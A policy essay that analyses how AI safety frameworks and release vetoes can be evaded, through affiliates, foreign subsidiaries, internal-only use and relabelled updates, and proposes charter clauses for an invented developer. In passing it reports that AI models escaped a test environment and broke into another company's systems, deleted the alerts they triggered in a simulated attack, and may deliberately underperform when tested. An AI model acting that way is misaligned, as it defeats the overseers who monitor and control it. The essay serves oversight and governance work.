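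The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The accusation was serious because a California law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

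OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

| | The critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the misalignment safeguards apply | Whenever a model is High for cybersecurity | Only when the model also has long-range autonomy |
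| Support in the framework | The list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy | The description of the risk refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Required | Not required |

The critics' reading fits the text better. The framework requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no other condition. But OpenAI's reading has some basis. A High rating in biology doesn't carry the same requirement, and the framework's main reason for having it in cybersecurity is the danger from an autonomous model. A separate entry under long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, but it is unclear whether the model must also have that autonomy.

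This part of the framework covers only "large-scale internal deployment", so releasing the model to the public without these safeguards would not break it by itself. The critics would also need to show that OpenAI was using the model widely inside the company, which is likely for a coding tool but harder for outsiders to prove.

OpenAI's position is weaker on the evidence. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Its system card describes the cybersecurity results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and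 deleted the alerts it had set off. OpenAI had told it to break into the network, and "improved" autonomy may still be below the threshold. Even so, OpenAI had good reason to be as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI could have updated its framework before the release but instead called it ambiguous afterwards. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules".

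That label goes further than the evidence. The closest parallel is FIN 46, the accounting rule under which a bank's own estimate of a crash could determine whether it had to consolidate a conduit. But the banks sold notes to outsiders to change the result, while OpenAI changed nothing about its model or the launch. It chose the more convenient reading of a rule it had written, and its Safety Advisory Group confirmed the judgment about autonomy. The dispute exposed a gap in the trigger, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose that reading to escape the safeguards.

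### The Critical threshold and internal deployment

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Several experts argued that the models had reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The rating matters most for internal use, because OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

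A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, or
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. He conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for argument, since the flaws the models used may not have included the most serious kind. But that phrase appears only in the first test. Under the second test, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was not new, that Hugging Face was not well protected, or that the models had received more than a general goal.

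OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the standard, but promised a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Two weeks later, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that OpenAI had assessed its earlier models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model in the July incident. It did not name the unreleased model.

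In the same statement, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a different model still in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) links this step to the Preparedness Framework. Work that met the new requirements could continue, so the halt was not complete. OpenAI could fairly reply that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that it was now specifying them.

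On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a more basic weakness. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It therefore paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which was estimated to require about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

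The July incident also weakened the defense OpenAI had used in February. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. OpenAI also rated at least one of them High. Even under OpenAI's own reading of its framework, large-scale internal use of such a model would require safeguards against misalignment. Partial monitoring may not have been enough, although the framework gives only examples of acceptable safeguards.

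None of this shows that OpenAI kept a model internal to avoid review. The framework covers major agents that the company uses only internally, and the August pauses were expensive. But the framework still leaves a gap, because OpenAI rates its own models and can run one for some time before it settles on a rating. A committee that reviews only releases would have had no reason to look at the unreleased model before the incident.

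The opposite problem arises when a company keeps using a model it considers too dangerous to release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

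The nearest precedent is a drug that stays in trials indefinitely, which FDA rules forbid. But a drug in testing earns its maker very little, while an AI developer can immediately use an unreleased model to write code and do research. The developer therefore loses less from a release veto than a drug company does from an FDA refusal, and has more reason to keep using the product. Employees who want to keep a dangerous model from the public are not trying to evade review. Still, Anthropic's point is correct, because in the July incident a model with no outside users harmed an outside company.

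### Releases to selected users

A company can have good reasons to give a model to selected users first. Mowshowitz describes a partnership that Anthropic announced in April 2026 with leading cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown flaws that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have helped attackers find such flaws before defenders had fixed them.

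When OpenAI prepared to launch Astra in September, it planned a broad release but let only a limited group of testers use the model's most powerful hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of models while most people still had no access.

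Mythos Preview resembles expanded access to unapproved drugs, because it went to people with a particular need before any general release. Astra is more like thalidomide after 1998, when the drug was on the market but patients could get it only through a strict program. But the FDA had to agree to the terms in both drug cases, while an AI developer usually chooses the users and sets the terms. The risk also falls on people other than the users, since the victims of a misused hacking tool had no part in the decision to supply it.

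Several features help to distinguish a limited release from a general launch under another name:

| | Limited release | General launch under another name |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Chosen for a particular need, such as repairing software | Almost anyone who signs up or pays |
| Permitted use | A stated purpose | Anything the ordinary product would allow |
| Price | Free, or enough to cover costs | Full commercial price |
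| Reach | The chosen users only | Their customers as well |
| Duration | Until a set date or decision | No planned end |

None of these features is decisive alone. A security company might reasonably pay full price, and some restrictions should last for years. But the number of users can be very misleading if a company ignores how many people the model reaches through them. A developer that supplies only ten companies has hardly limited access if one of them puts the model into a search engine, as Microsoft did in India.

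A program's name can also mislead. OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, but according to the system card, anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default. Only people who often used them for higher-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI also monitored accounts and could cut users off. These measures were a real safeguard against misuse after a general launch, but they did not restrict the launch itself.

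Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a restricted model can also get some of the publicity of a full release. A high ranking is only weak evidence of a disguised launch, because outside testing also gives the public useful information about a model. A developer could equally limit access out of caution, because it is short of computing power, or to build demand, and outsiders cannot tell which from the form of the release.

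The restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra do not look like attempts to avoid review. Both companies announced the restrictions publicly and gave up potential customers by imposing them.

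## Deciding what an AI release veto should cover

Several of the disputes at AI developers turned on a few words in a company's own rules, such as "large-scale internal deployment". A board can look for weak words in advance by testing its rule against launches that management might want. Take Fernhill, an invented AI developer whose charter lets a safety committee block the "public release of a new frontier model by the company". (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.)

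Suppose the committee has doubts about Fernhill's latest model, F5. Management could still put F5 to work in four ways:

1. An affiliate serves it to customers.
2. A foreign subsidiary launches it first.
3. Fernhill uses it only internally.
4. Fernhill launches it as an update to F4, which the committee has already approved.

Each move falls outside the literal meaning of at least one word in the charter, and each could have an innocent explanation. The charter's wording therefore has to apply even if nobody can prove a motive.

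### An affiliate serves the model

Fernhill and an investment fund set up a company called Fernhill Cloud. The fund owns 60% and Fernhill owns 40%, but Fernhill supplies the engineers, takes 70% of the profits and can withdraw the model at any time. Fernhill Cloud then sells access to F5 to anyone with a credit card. Read literally, a veto over releases by "the company" would not apply, because Fernhill itself has released nothing.

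Fernhill has both power over Fernhill Cloud and a significant financial interest in it, the two conditions in the accounting rule FAS 167. The charter could borrow them:

*The committee may block the release of a new frontier model by the company, or by any entity that the company controls or from which it could make significant gains or losses.*

FAS 167 requires both conditions, partly because accountants want only one company to consolidate each entity. Double counting isn't a problem in a safety review. If two companies' committees both examine F5, it has had two reviews, so either condition can be enough.

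To apply the clause, the committee would need the shareholders' agreement, the license for F5, and any loans or guarantees. It would also need to know who can change the model, cut off a customer, or shut down the service. It should ask whether Fernhill would rescue Fernhill Cloud even if it had no duty to, a possibility bank supervisors call step-in risk.

But money is a much better guide to responsibility than to danger. If a criminal uses F5 to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, and the attack may barely affect Fernhill's accounts. An affiliate in which Fernhill has a tiny stake could do as much damage as one it owns outright.

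Fernhill also can't take back a model the way a bank takes back assets. Citigroup could return assets to its balance sheet in a day because it only had to change its accounts. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Fernhill can order an affiliate to delete its copy but can't be sure that no other copy exists.

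SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had the same limit. It required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models "controlled by a developer", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The EU's voluntary code for AI developers likewise requires them to secure a model's weights only until the weights are public or securely deleted, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

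Fernhill's committee therefore needs the power to block both the transfer of weights and the launch that follows. If Fernhill keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access, it can cut off a customer later. OpenAI did this in 2026 to users linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, whom it suspected of training a rival model on its output, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). But OpenAI could not take back the output those users already had.

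### What California law says about affiliates

SB 53, the California law now in force, would not settle the question for Fernhill. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. But the law uses the term only to decide whether a developer and its affiliates together exceed $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for its strictest duties. The duties themselves fall on the developer that trained the model.

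A developer must publish a safety report when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which means making it available to a "third party". The law's definitions neither include affiliates as third parties nor exclude them. If affiliates count, Fernhill must publish a report as soon as it gives F5 to Fernhill Cloud. If they don't, Fernhill could argue that it hasn't deployed F5, and that Fernhill Cloud, which has, doesn't have to report because it didn't train the model. A court might well reject this argument, but Fernhill could make it again under a charter that copied the law's wording.

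SB 1047 went further. It told courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met:

- The companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability.
- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order.

This would have been useful against a shell company with no money. It is a poor model for a veto, because a court applies it after a violation and someone has to prove what the companies intended. Fernhill could say, perhaps truthfully, that it needed the fund's money to pay for servers.

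Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, worry less about such evasion. They want AI law to cover large developers instead of particular models, and suggest, as an example, a threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending. A developer could try to split its spending among several companies, but they point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one in areas such as bankruptcy, labor law and banking. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

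That is probably right about crude attempts, such as ten new subsidiaries that each spend $150 million. It is less convincing for a joint venture with a real outside investor. Meta's Hyperion venture is public, yet informed people still disagree about whether Meta controls it.

### A foreign subsidiary launches it first

Fernhill Asia, a subsidiary in Singapore, launches F5 there in March. Fernhill launches it at home in May and tells the committee that F5 is no longer new. With one launch abroad, Fernhill has avoided two terms of the charter, "by the company" and "new". Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India showed that a model can easily reach the public abroad before its reviewers hear of it.

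Companies in other industries have used foreign subsidiaries to get around restrictions. The Atlantic Council describes how the Israeli spyware company QuaDream set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted the company. Customers can use subsidiaries too. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of three Chinese groups that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. This was legal because the restrictions on the parent companies did not extend to their subsidiaries' use of AI.

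A test like the CFTC's, based on where staff arranged a swap, would give Fernhill this clause:

*The committee may block the launch of a frontier model in any country if people at the company's main offices did a substantial part of the work of training it, preparing it for launch or running it.*

Here the committee would need evidence of what people did, which an organization chart won't show. Staff time records would help, as would the locations of the weights and of the computers that trained the model. The committee could also ask who wrote the launch plan and who has to respond when the service fails at night. If a team at headquarters does this work, Fernhill Asia contributes little to the release besides its name.

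Fernhill could easily avoid the location clause by moving the work to Singapore, but the affiliate clause would still apply because Fernhill controls its subsidiary. The location clause is most useful when headquarters staff build F5 for an independent Singapore company for a modest fixed fee. Fernhill would then neither control that company nor share in its results, so only the location of the work would connect Fernhill to the launch.

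A company committee also has an advantage over a national regulator. The CFTC had to consider whether it was intruding on foreign regulators, but a board can give its subsidiaries the same instructions in every country, as long as they obey local law.

EU law uses a different test, the location of the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI guidelines explains that a company based outside the EU is covered if it makes a general-purpose model available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product. The law firm Freshfields adds physical copies and copies on a customer's own computers, and notes that the model can be free. Fernhill could use this list to define "launch", since it would cover private contracts as well as public websites, but should leave out the geographical limit. A launch in Singapore would not count under the EU test until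 F5 reached the EU market, and by then Fernhill might already have given the weights to customers in Asia.

### The company uses the model only internally

In the third case, Fernhill uses F5 only internally. About 400 researchers use it, and it writes code that goes into Fernhill's products. The committee has nothing to block because there is no public release.

The two California texts treat internal use differently. Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must describe, among other things, how it reviews risks before deciding to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law doesn't define. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. According to a California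 Legislature analysis, an amendment removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

SB 1047 was much stricter. A developer would have had to assess a model and put safeguards in place before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. It could not have used the model at all if the risk of catastrophic harm was unreasonable. F5 would have needed an assessment before it wrote any product code.

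Even that line has a weakness, because models can be dangerous during evaluation too. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment. SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity protections and a means of shutdown before training began, which might have helped, but its main assessment would have come later.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to consider the models they are developing and using, as well as those they sell. They must also decide at each stage whether to proceed. But the underlying law mainly covers models on the EU market. According to the European Commission, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. F5's work on product code might qualify, while pure research probably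 would not.

### A score for internal models

Bank regulators give each asset a risk weight, and a similar score could tell Fernhill's committee which internal models to review. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes one for models that developers use internally:

**score = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Compute is the number of calculations used in training. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A higher score means stricter controls.

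Mehta's worked example is an internal research agent with about 400 users. Its reach extends beyond them because it writes to a pipeline that feeds other software. Compute is measured in septillions (10^24) of operations.

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 300 | 300 |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | **31.5** | **about 64** |

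The strictest tier in the example starts at 50. The best estimate is below 50, but Mehta uses the cautious estimate, which puts the model in the strictest tier. The developer had disclosed only part of what the agent could do, and this widened the range for autonomy, so a developer that reveals less gets a higher score. This is a good rule for a committee too, because it gives management a reason to answer questions.

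A very capable model with no connection to anything has a reach of zero, and because reach is multiplied into the score, its score is also zero. To fix this, Mehta sets a small minimum reach score for any model above a certain level of capability, and recalculates the score whenever the model's reach changes.

Mehta doesn't give a figure for the minimum. If it were 0.05, the model in the example would score 10.5 with the best estimate of autonomy, far below the strictest tier. That is better than zero, but it still assumes that the isolation works, which it did not in the Hugging Face incident. Mehta partly deals with this by letting a dangerous test result tighten controls at once, whatever the score. Fernhill could build the same protection into its clause by treating capability and reach as alternatives:

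*The committee may block any use of a model, inside or outside the company, once either its capability or its reach passes a level that the committee has set.*

To assess reach, the committee would need a list of the people and software agents with access to F5, the tools they can use with it, and every system that receives its output. Server logs can confirm much of this list.

An AI model's capability is harder to check than a bank's accounts. Bank auditors can check that assets equal debts plus equity, but Mehta concedes that AI capability has no such accounting identity. Testing can also mislead, because some models deliberately perform worse when they recognize a test.

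The committee should therefore ask who did the testing and how much access they had. In Mehta's example, three teams spent 1,680 hours looking for dangerous behavior. He gives less weight to testers who depend on the developer or can't examine the model's internals, which reduces the total to 588 hours, short of the 1,000 he suggests for the strictest tier. The weights and thresholds are his own illustrations and aren't yet based on data, but discounting the hours makes sense. Fernhill's own staff did most of the testing of F5, and they want it launched.

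Mehta's scale measures autonomy and reach against the industry's leaders, so F5's score would fall as rivals built more autonomous models, even though F5 was as dangerous as before. That may suit a regulator with limited staff, but a company committee should use fixed levels and change them only by an open decision.

### The company calls the launch an update

Finally, Fernhill trains F4 further, calls the result F4.1 and releases it as an update. The charter covers only "new" models. Developers often build on existing models, so "new" has no obvious technical meaning.

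Suppose Fernhill trained F4 with 300 septillion operations and spends another 40 septillion, at a cost of $20 million, on teaching it to write software. The extra training increases the total by 13%, but it also makes the model much better at breaking into computers. Existing rules would treat the update in different ways:

| Rule | When a change counts | F4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for a company that modifies someone else's model | The change uses more than a third of the original training compute | Would not count |
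| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Further training uses at least 30 septillion operations and costs more than $10 million | Would count |
| SB 53 | The developer has "substantially modified" the model | Depends on the developer's own criteria |

None of these rules measures the change that worries the committee. Training compute was once a fair proxy for capability because developers improved models mostly by making the initial training run larger. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this link has weakened as developers have turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding.

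Developers can also count compute selectively. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, leaving out the cost of R1, a stronger model it had used to teach V3. Fernhill could similarly use a powerful model that it never releases to improve F4, and leave out the compute used to train that model. The paper recommends counting everything a developer spends on a project and requiring an itemized report that outsiders can audit.

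A better clause would ignore the name of the launch and look at its effects:

*The committee may block any change to a model, or to the tools and other models connected to it, that could significantly increase what it can do or how many people and systems it can affect, whatever the company calls the change.*

The words about tools and other models matter because a company can create a dangerous system without training anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a powerful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. Fernhill's committee might sensibly approve each model on its own, but connecting them could create a serious risk even though neither is new.

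The committee would need results from the same tests before and after the change, run with the tools that customers will have. It should compare F4.1 with the last version it reviewed, not with last week's. If ten updates each raise a test score by 3%, no single update looks significant, but the total rise is about 34%.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a trigger based on dangerous capability gives developers a reason not to look for danger, since a company that doesn't test for hacking ability won't find it. The committee can remove this incentive by treating an untested capability as if it had crossed the threshold.

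### How broad the wording should be

The new clauses would also cover actions that aren't meant to evade the veto. A price cut could double the number of F4's users, and so its reach, without making the model more dangerous to each of them. The location clause could cover a Fernhill engineer who helps a foreign university adapt a frontier model to translate medical forms. If all such work had to wait for the committee, managers would soon ask the board, with some justification, to narrow the committee's powers.

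The EU code handles this with two levels of review. Developers run quick, often automated tests at set points, such as when more users get access or a model gets new tools. They do a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and can start one earlier if the quick tests suggest a problem. If Fernhill makes 50 changes a year and a full review takes three weeks, reviewing them all would take 150 weeks. If each change gets a one-day quick test and only four need a full review, the total is 50 days of testing and 12 weeks of review.

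A change that only makes a model safer should not have to wait, because delaying an urgent security fix could do more harm than the fix would. Casper and colleagues make a similar exception when counting compute, but they warn that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work, so they want an auditable justification for each exemption.

Broad wording also makes the rule less predictable. Fernhill's managers can easily tell whether they are launching a model called F5 to the public, but they can't be sure what the committee will regard as a "significant" gain. SB 53 favors certainty. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's main definitions, it must consider whether developers can apply them before training starts, how simple they are, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The EU code is more flexible, asking developers to interpret it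 in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing serious risks.

Fernhill could combine the two. It could keep a short list of what always needs review, such as any launch by an entity in which Fernhill owns at least 20%, or any service with more than 10,000 users, and let the committee add cases that the list misses. The list should never include exemptions, because a company that knows a 19% stake is exempt will buy 19%. Managers who want certainty could ask the committee for a ruling in advance.

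Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these definitions by applying the rule to developers rather than models. A covered developer would report regularly on new capabilities in all its models, including those still in training. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called this a new model, an update or a new kind of training.

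They accept that such a law could miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread widely. That matters less for Fernhill, whose committee oversees only one group of companies. Regular reports would also show the committee what Fernhill was building long before anyone proposed a launch. But the committee would have nothing to veto until management proposed a specific step, and someone must still decide which steps are "major". If management decides alone, it can avoid the committee by calling a step minor, just as it could once call F5 an update.

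## Exemptions, reporting and enforcement for an AI release veto

Fernhill's broader charter would let the committee hold up almost any outside use of F5, including uses the committee should want, such as letting a few security engineers try the model before criminals have a similar one. Fernhill therefore needs an exemption for limited previews, with terms that stop a preview from turning into a launch. It also needs a reason to obey its charter, since a company can ignore its own rules more easily than a drug company can ignore the FDA.

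### An exemption for limited previews

The FDA's expanded-access rules allow the supply of unapproved drugs on terms that keep it small and visible. Most of these terms carry over to a model:

*The company may give outside users a preview of a model that the committee has not reviewed. It must first register the preview's purpose, the name of each user, the maximum number of users and an end date. All previews of one model together may have no more than 300 users and last no more than 90 days, unless the committee agrees. The company must report serious incidents to the committee within 24 hours and may not market the preview as a finished product. Any other use needs a full review.*

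The limits apply to all previews together because Fernhill could otherwise run ten previews of 300 users each, or start a new one the day the last one ended. The final sentence follows *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that governments license frontier models. A regulator would list the conditions in which a developer may deploy a model, and every other deployment would be illegal. This is safer than a list of banned uses because nobody has to foresee every abuse.

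Suppose Fernhill opens a preview of F5 on March 1 to find and fix flaws in hospital software. It registers 200 engineers at eight software companies, a maximum of 300 users and an end date of May 30. The preview then grows:

| Date | What happens | People using F5 | Condition that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The preview opens | 200 | None |
| March 20 | Fernhill registers 60 more engineers | 260 | None |
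| April 5 | Fernhill registers 20 more, and one company uses F5 to write payroll software | 280 | Stated purpose |
| April 18 | Another company builds F5 into a help service for hospital staff | 2,300 | Named users and the cap |
| May 6 | F5 deletes a hospital's appointment records | 6,000 | Incident report |
| May 20 | Fernhill advertises the help service and calls F5 its best model yet | 15,000 | No marketing |
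| May 30 | The registered period ends | 20,000 | End date |
| June 30 | The service is still running | 50,000 | No new one |

With every condition in force, F5 would go back to the committee on April 5, when it had 280 users. If the charter contained only the end date, the committee would not see F5 until it had 20,000.

The purpose condition applies earliest in this example but is the hardest to check, because Fernhill would have to monitor what its customers do with the model. The cap is easier to check if Fernhill counts the right people. The hospital staff reach F5 through another company's service, so they have no accounts with Fernhill. If "user" means an account holder, the preview still has 280 users at the end of June and never exceeds its cap. The charter should count everyone who can use the model, including people who reach it through a customer's product.

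The cap also makes the end date easier to enforce, because cutting off 300 engineers is much easier than cutting off the thousands of hospital workers who may depend on the help service by May 30. With that many users, the committee would be under great pressure to extend the service. The FDA had a similar problem with compounded weight-loss drugs.

An incident report should lead to a decision by the committee, not an automatic shutdown. If every report ended the preview, Fernhill's staff would have a good reason not to file one. Hiding an incident should end the preview automatically. The 24-hour deadline is stricter than the one in California's SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), SB 53 generally gives companies 15 days to report an incident that causes harm, and 24 hours only if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious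 injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models lasted about two and a half days, so a report made within 15 days could have reached the committee far too late.

Fernhill may have good reasons to let a preview grow, and it could borrow a method from the FDA. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make without a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this "the standout innovation" in the FDA's regulation of such devices. Fernhill could propose 200 users in March, 1,000 in April if there has been no serious incident, and 3,000 in May. The committee would approve the plan once and step in only if the preview departed from it. According to the same paper, the FDA monitors devices less closely after approval than before it. A growth plan would have the same weakness, because it would depend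 on the quality of the incident reports.

### What strict terms would delay

Strict terms have a drawback that may be serious for security tools. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the federal government and "trusted partners" early access to new models so that they can find and fix software flaws, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. A limit of 300 named engineers would shut out most hospitals, including some whose own staff might have found a flaw in time.

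Delay can also use up the defenders' head start. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks as saying in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. If he was right, a three-week review would take up about a ninth of the defenders' time. *Certified Safe* counts regulatory delay among the most serious problems for AI licensing. It reports that the FDA cut its median review time for new drugs from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would be far too slow for AI, where it estimates that no company's lead lasts more than a year.

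Previews also provide safety evidence. Developers can't fully anticipate a model's behavior before deployment, partly because users find new uses for it, according to earlier research cited in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). A committee that refuses every preview until it has more evidence may prevent that evidence from being collected.

These are good reasons to decide quickly but weaker reasons to drop the conditions, because most of the conditions take little time to meet. Fernhill can start a preview for 200 people as soon as it has registered them, without anyone's approval. If a new attack is spreading through hospitals, the committee's chair could approve a larger preview by phone and receive the paperwork later, as the FDA does for a single patient in an emergency.

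However, the committee's silence should not count as approval, the way the FDA's silence did under the 1938 drug law. Frances Kelsey objected to the thalidomide application before the FDA's deadline, but an overworked committee might not object in time.

### Who decides that no review is needed

Most changes to a model will never reach the committee because somebody decides they don't have to. Of the 50 changes a year in the earlier example, 46 would get no full review. A manager who wanted to avoid the committee would try to have F5 counted among the 46.

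OpenAI's history shows how much can depend on such decisions. The central question in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was what a lawyer had said about the need for a review, and a signed note would probably have settled it. Not For Private Gain describes another decision, made weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, staff linked suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The advice may have looked reasonable at the time, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about it.

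A decision not to review can also rest on a review that was reassuring mainly because its scope was too narrow. Lehman's English legal opinion on Repo 105, for example, left out American accounting rules and the American firms' refusals.

Fernhill should therefore require a short written record of every decision that no review is needed. It should contain:

- the change, and the exact question the reviewer answered
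- the tests and other facts the reviewer relied on
- anything relevant that the reviewer did not examine
- any other opinion Fernhill sought on the same question, including refusals to give one
- the reviewer's name and signature

The reviewer should work outside the product team and have no bonus that depends on the launch. The record should go to the committee before the launch, and the committee should be able to call for a full review anyway. Reading 46 records a year at ten minutes each would take less than eight hours.

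A signature makes one person responsible, which encourages care and makes it harder for a manager to claim later that someone else approved the launch. Records also help outsiders. The AI Now Institute, a research group that convened a panel of experts on the FDA, argues that record-keeping inside AI companies would provide "legal hooks for ex-post enforcement", meaning evidence for a case brought after something has gone wrong. Company lawyers may therefore advise staff to write as little as possible, so the charter should specify what the records must contain.

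### Why a company might ignore its own charter

Suppose Fernhill's management launches F5 over the committee's objection. The committee can complain to the full board, which can dismiss the chief executive. But the directors may own shares that rise with the launch, so they may prefer to forgive management. Management could then face no penalty inside Fernhill, in which case even the certainty of being caught would not deter it.

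The older controls in finance and medicine had much more legal backing than an AI release veto has. Merrell faced a federal agency, investors could sue Lehman's executives and auditors, and the law rewarded the Neurontin whistleblower.

Even legal penalties can be too small. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong reason to obey because they can't sell a drug without approval, whereas rich technology companies treat fines as "a budget line". Fernhill could make approval a similar precondition by programming its servers to refuse any model without the committee's electronic sign-off. Management would then have to disable the control deliberately to bypass the committee, which would leave a trace. But the engineers who run the servers report to management, so somebody outside the company still has to be able to find out and act.

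### Outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside scrutiny. It proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, and that they examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff. At Fernhill, they could compare the list of models running on its servers with the committee's approvals and the records of decisions not to review.

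The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access and take less on trust. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, so Fernhill could not buy an audit that would reliably catch managers determined to hide a launch.

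Auditors have their own incentives. Ernst & Young accepted Lehman's accounts although it had treated far smaller changes in leverage as material in its own papers. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. They also want a body to supervise auditors, like the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron. Because an audit can go out of date within days, they propose that new releases and serious incidents trigger further checks.

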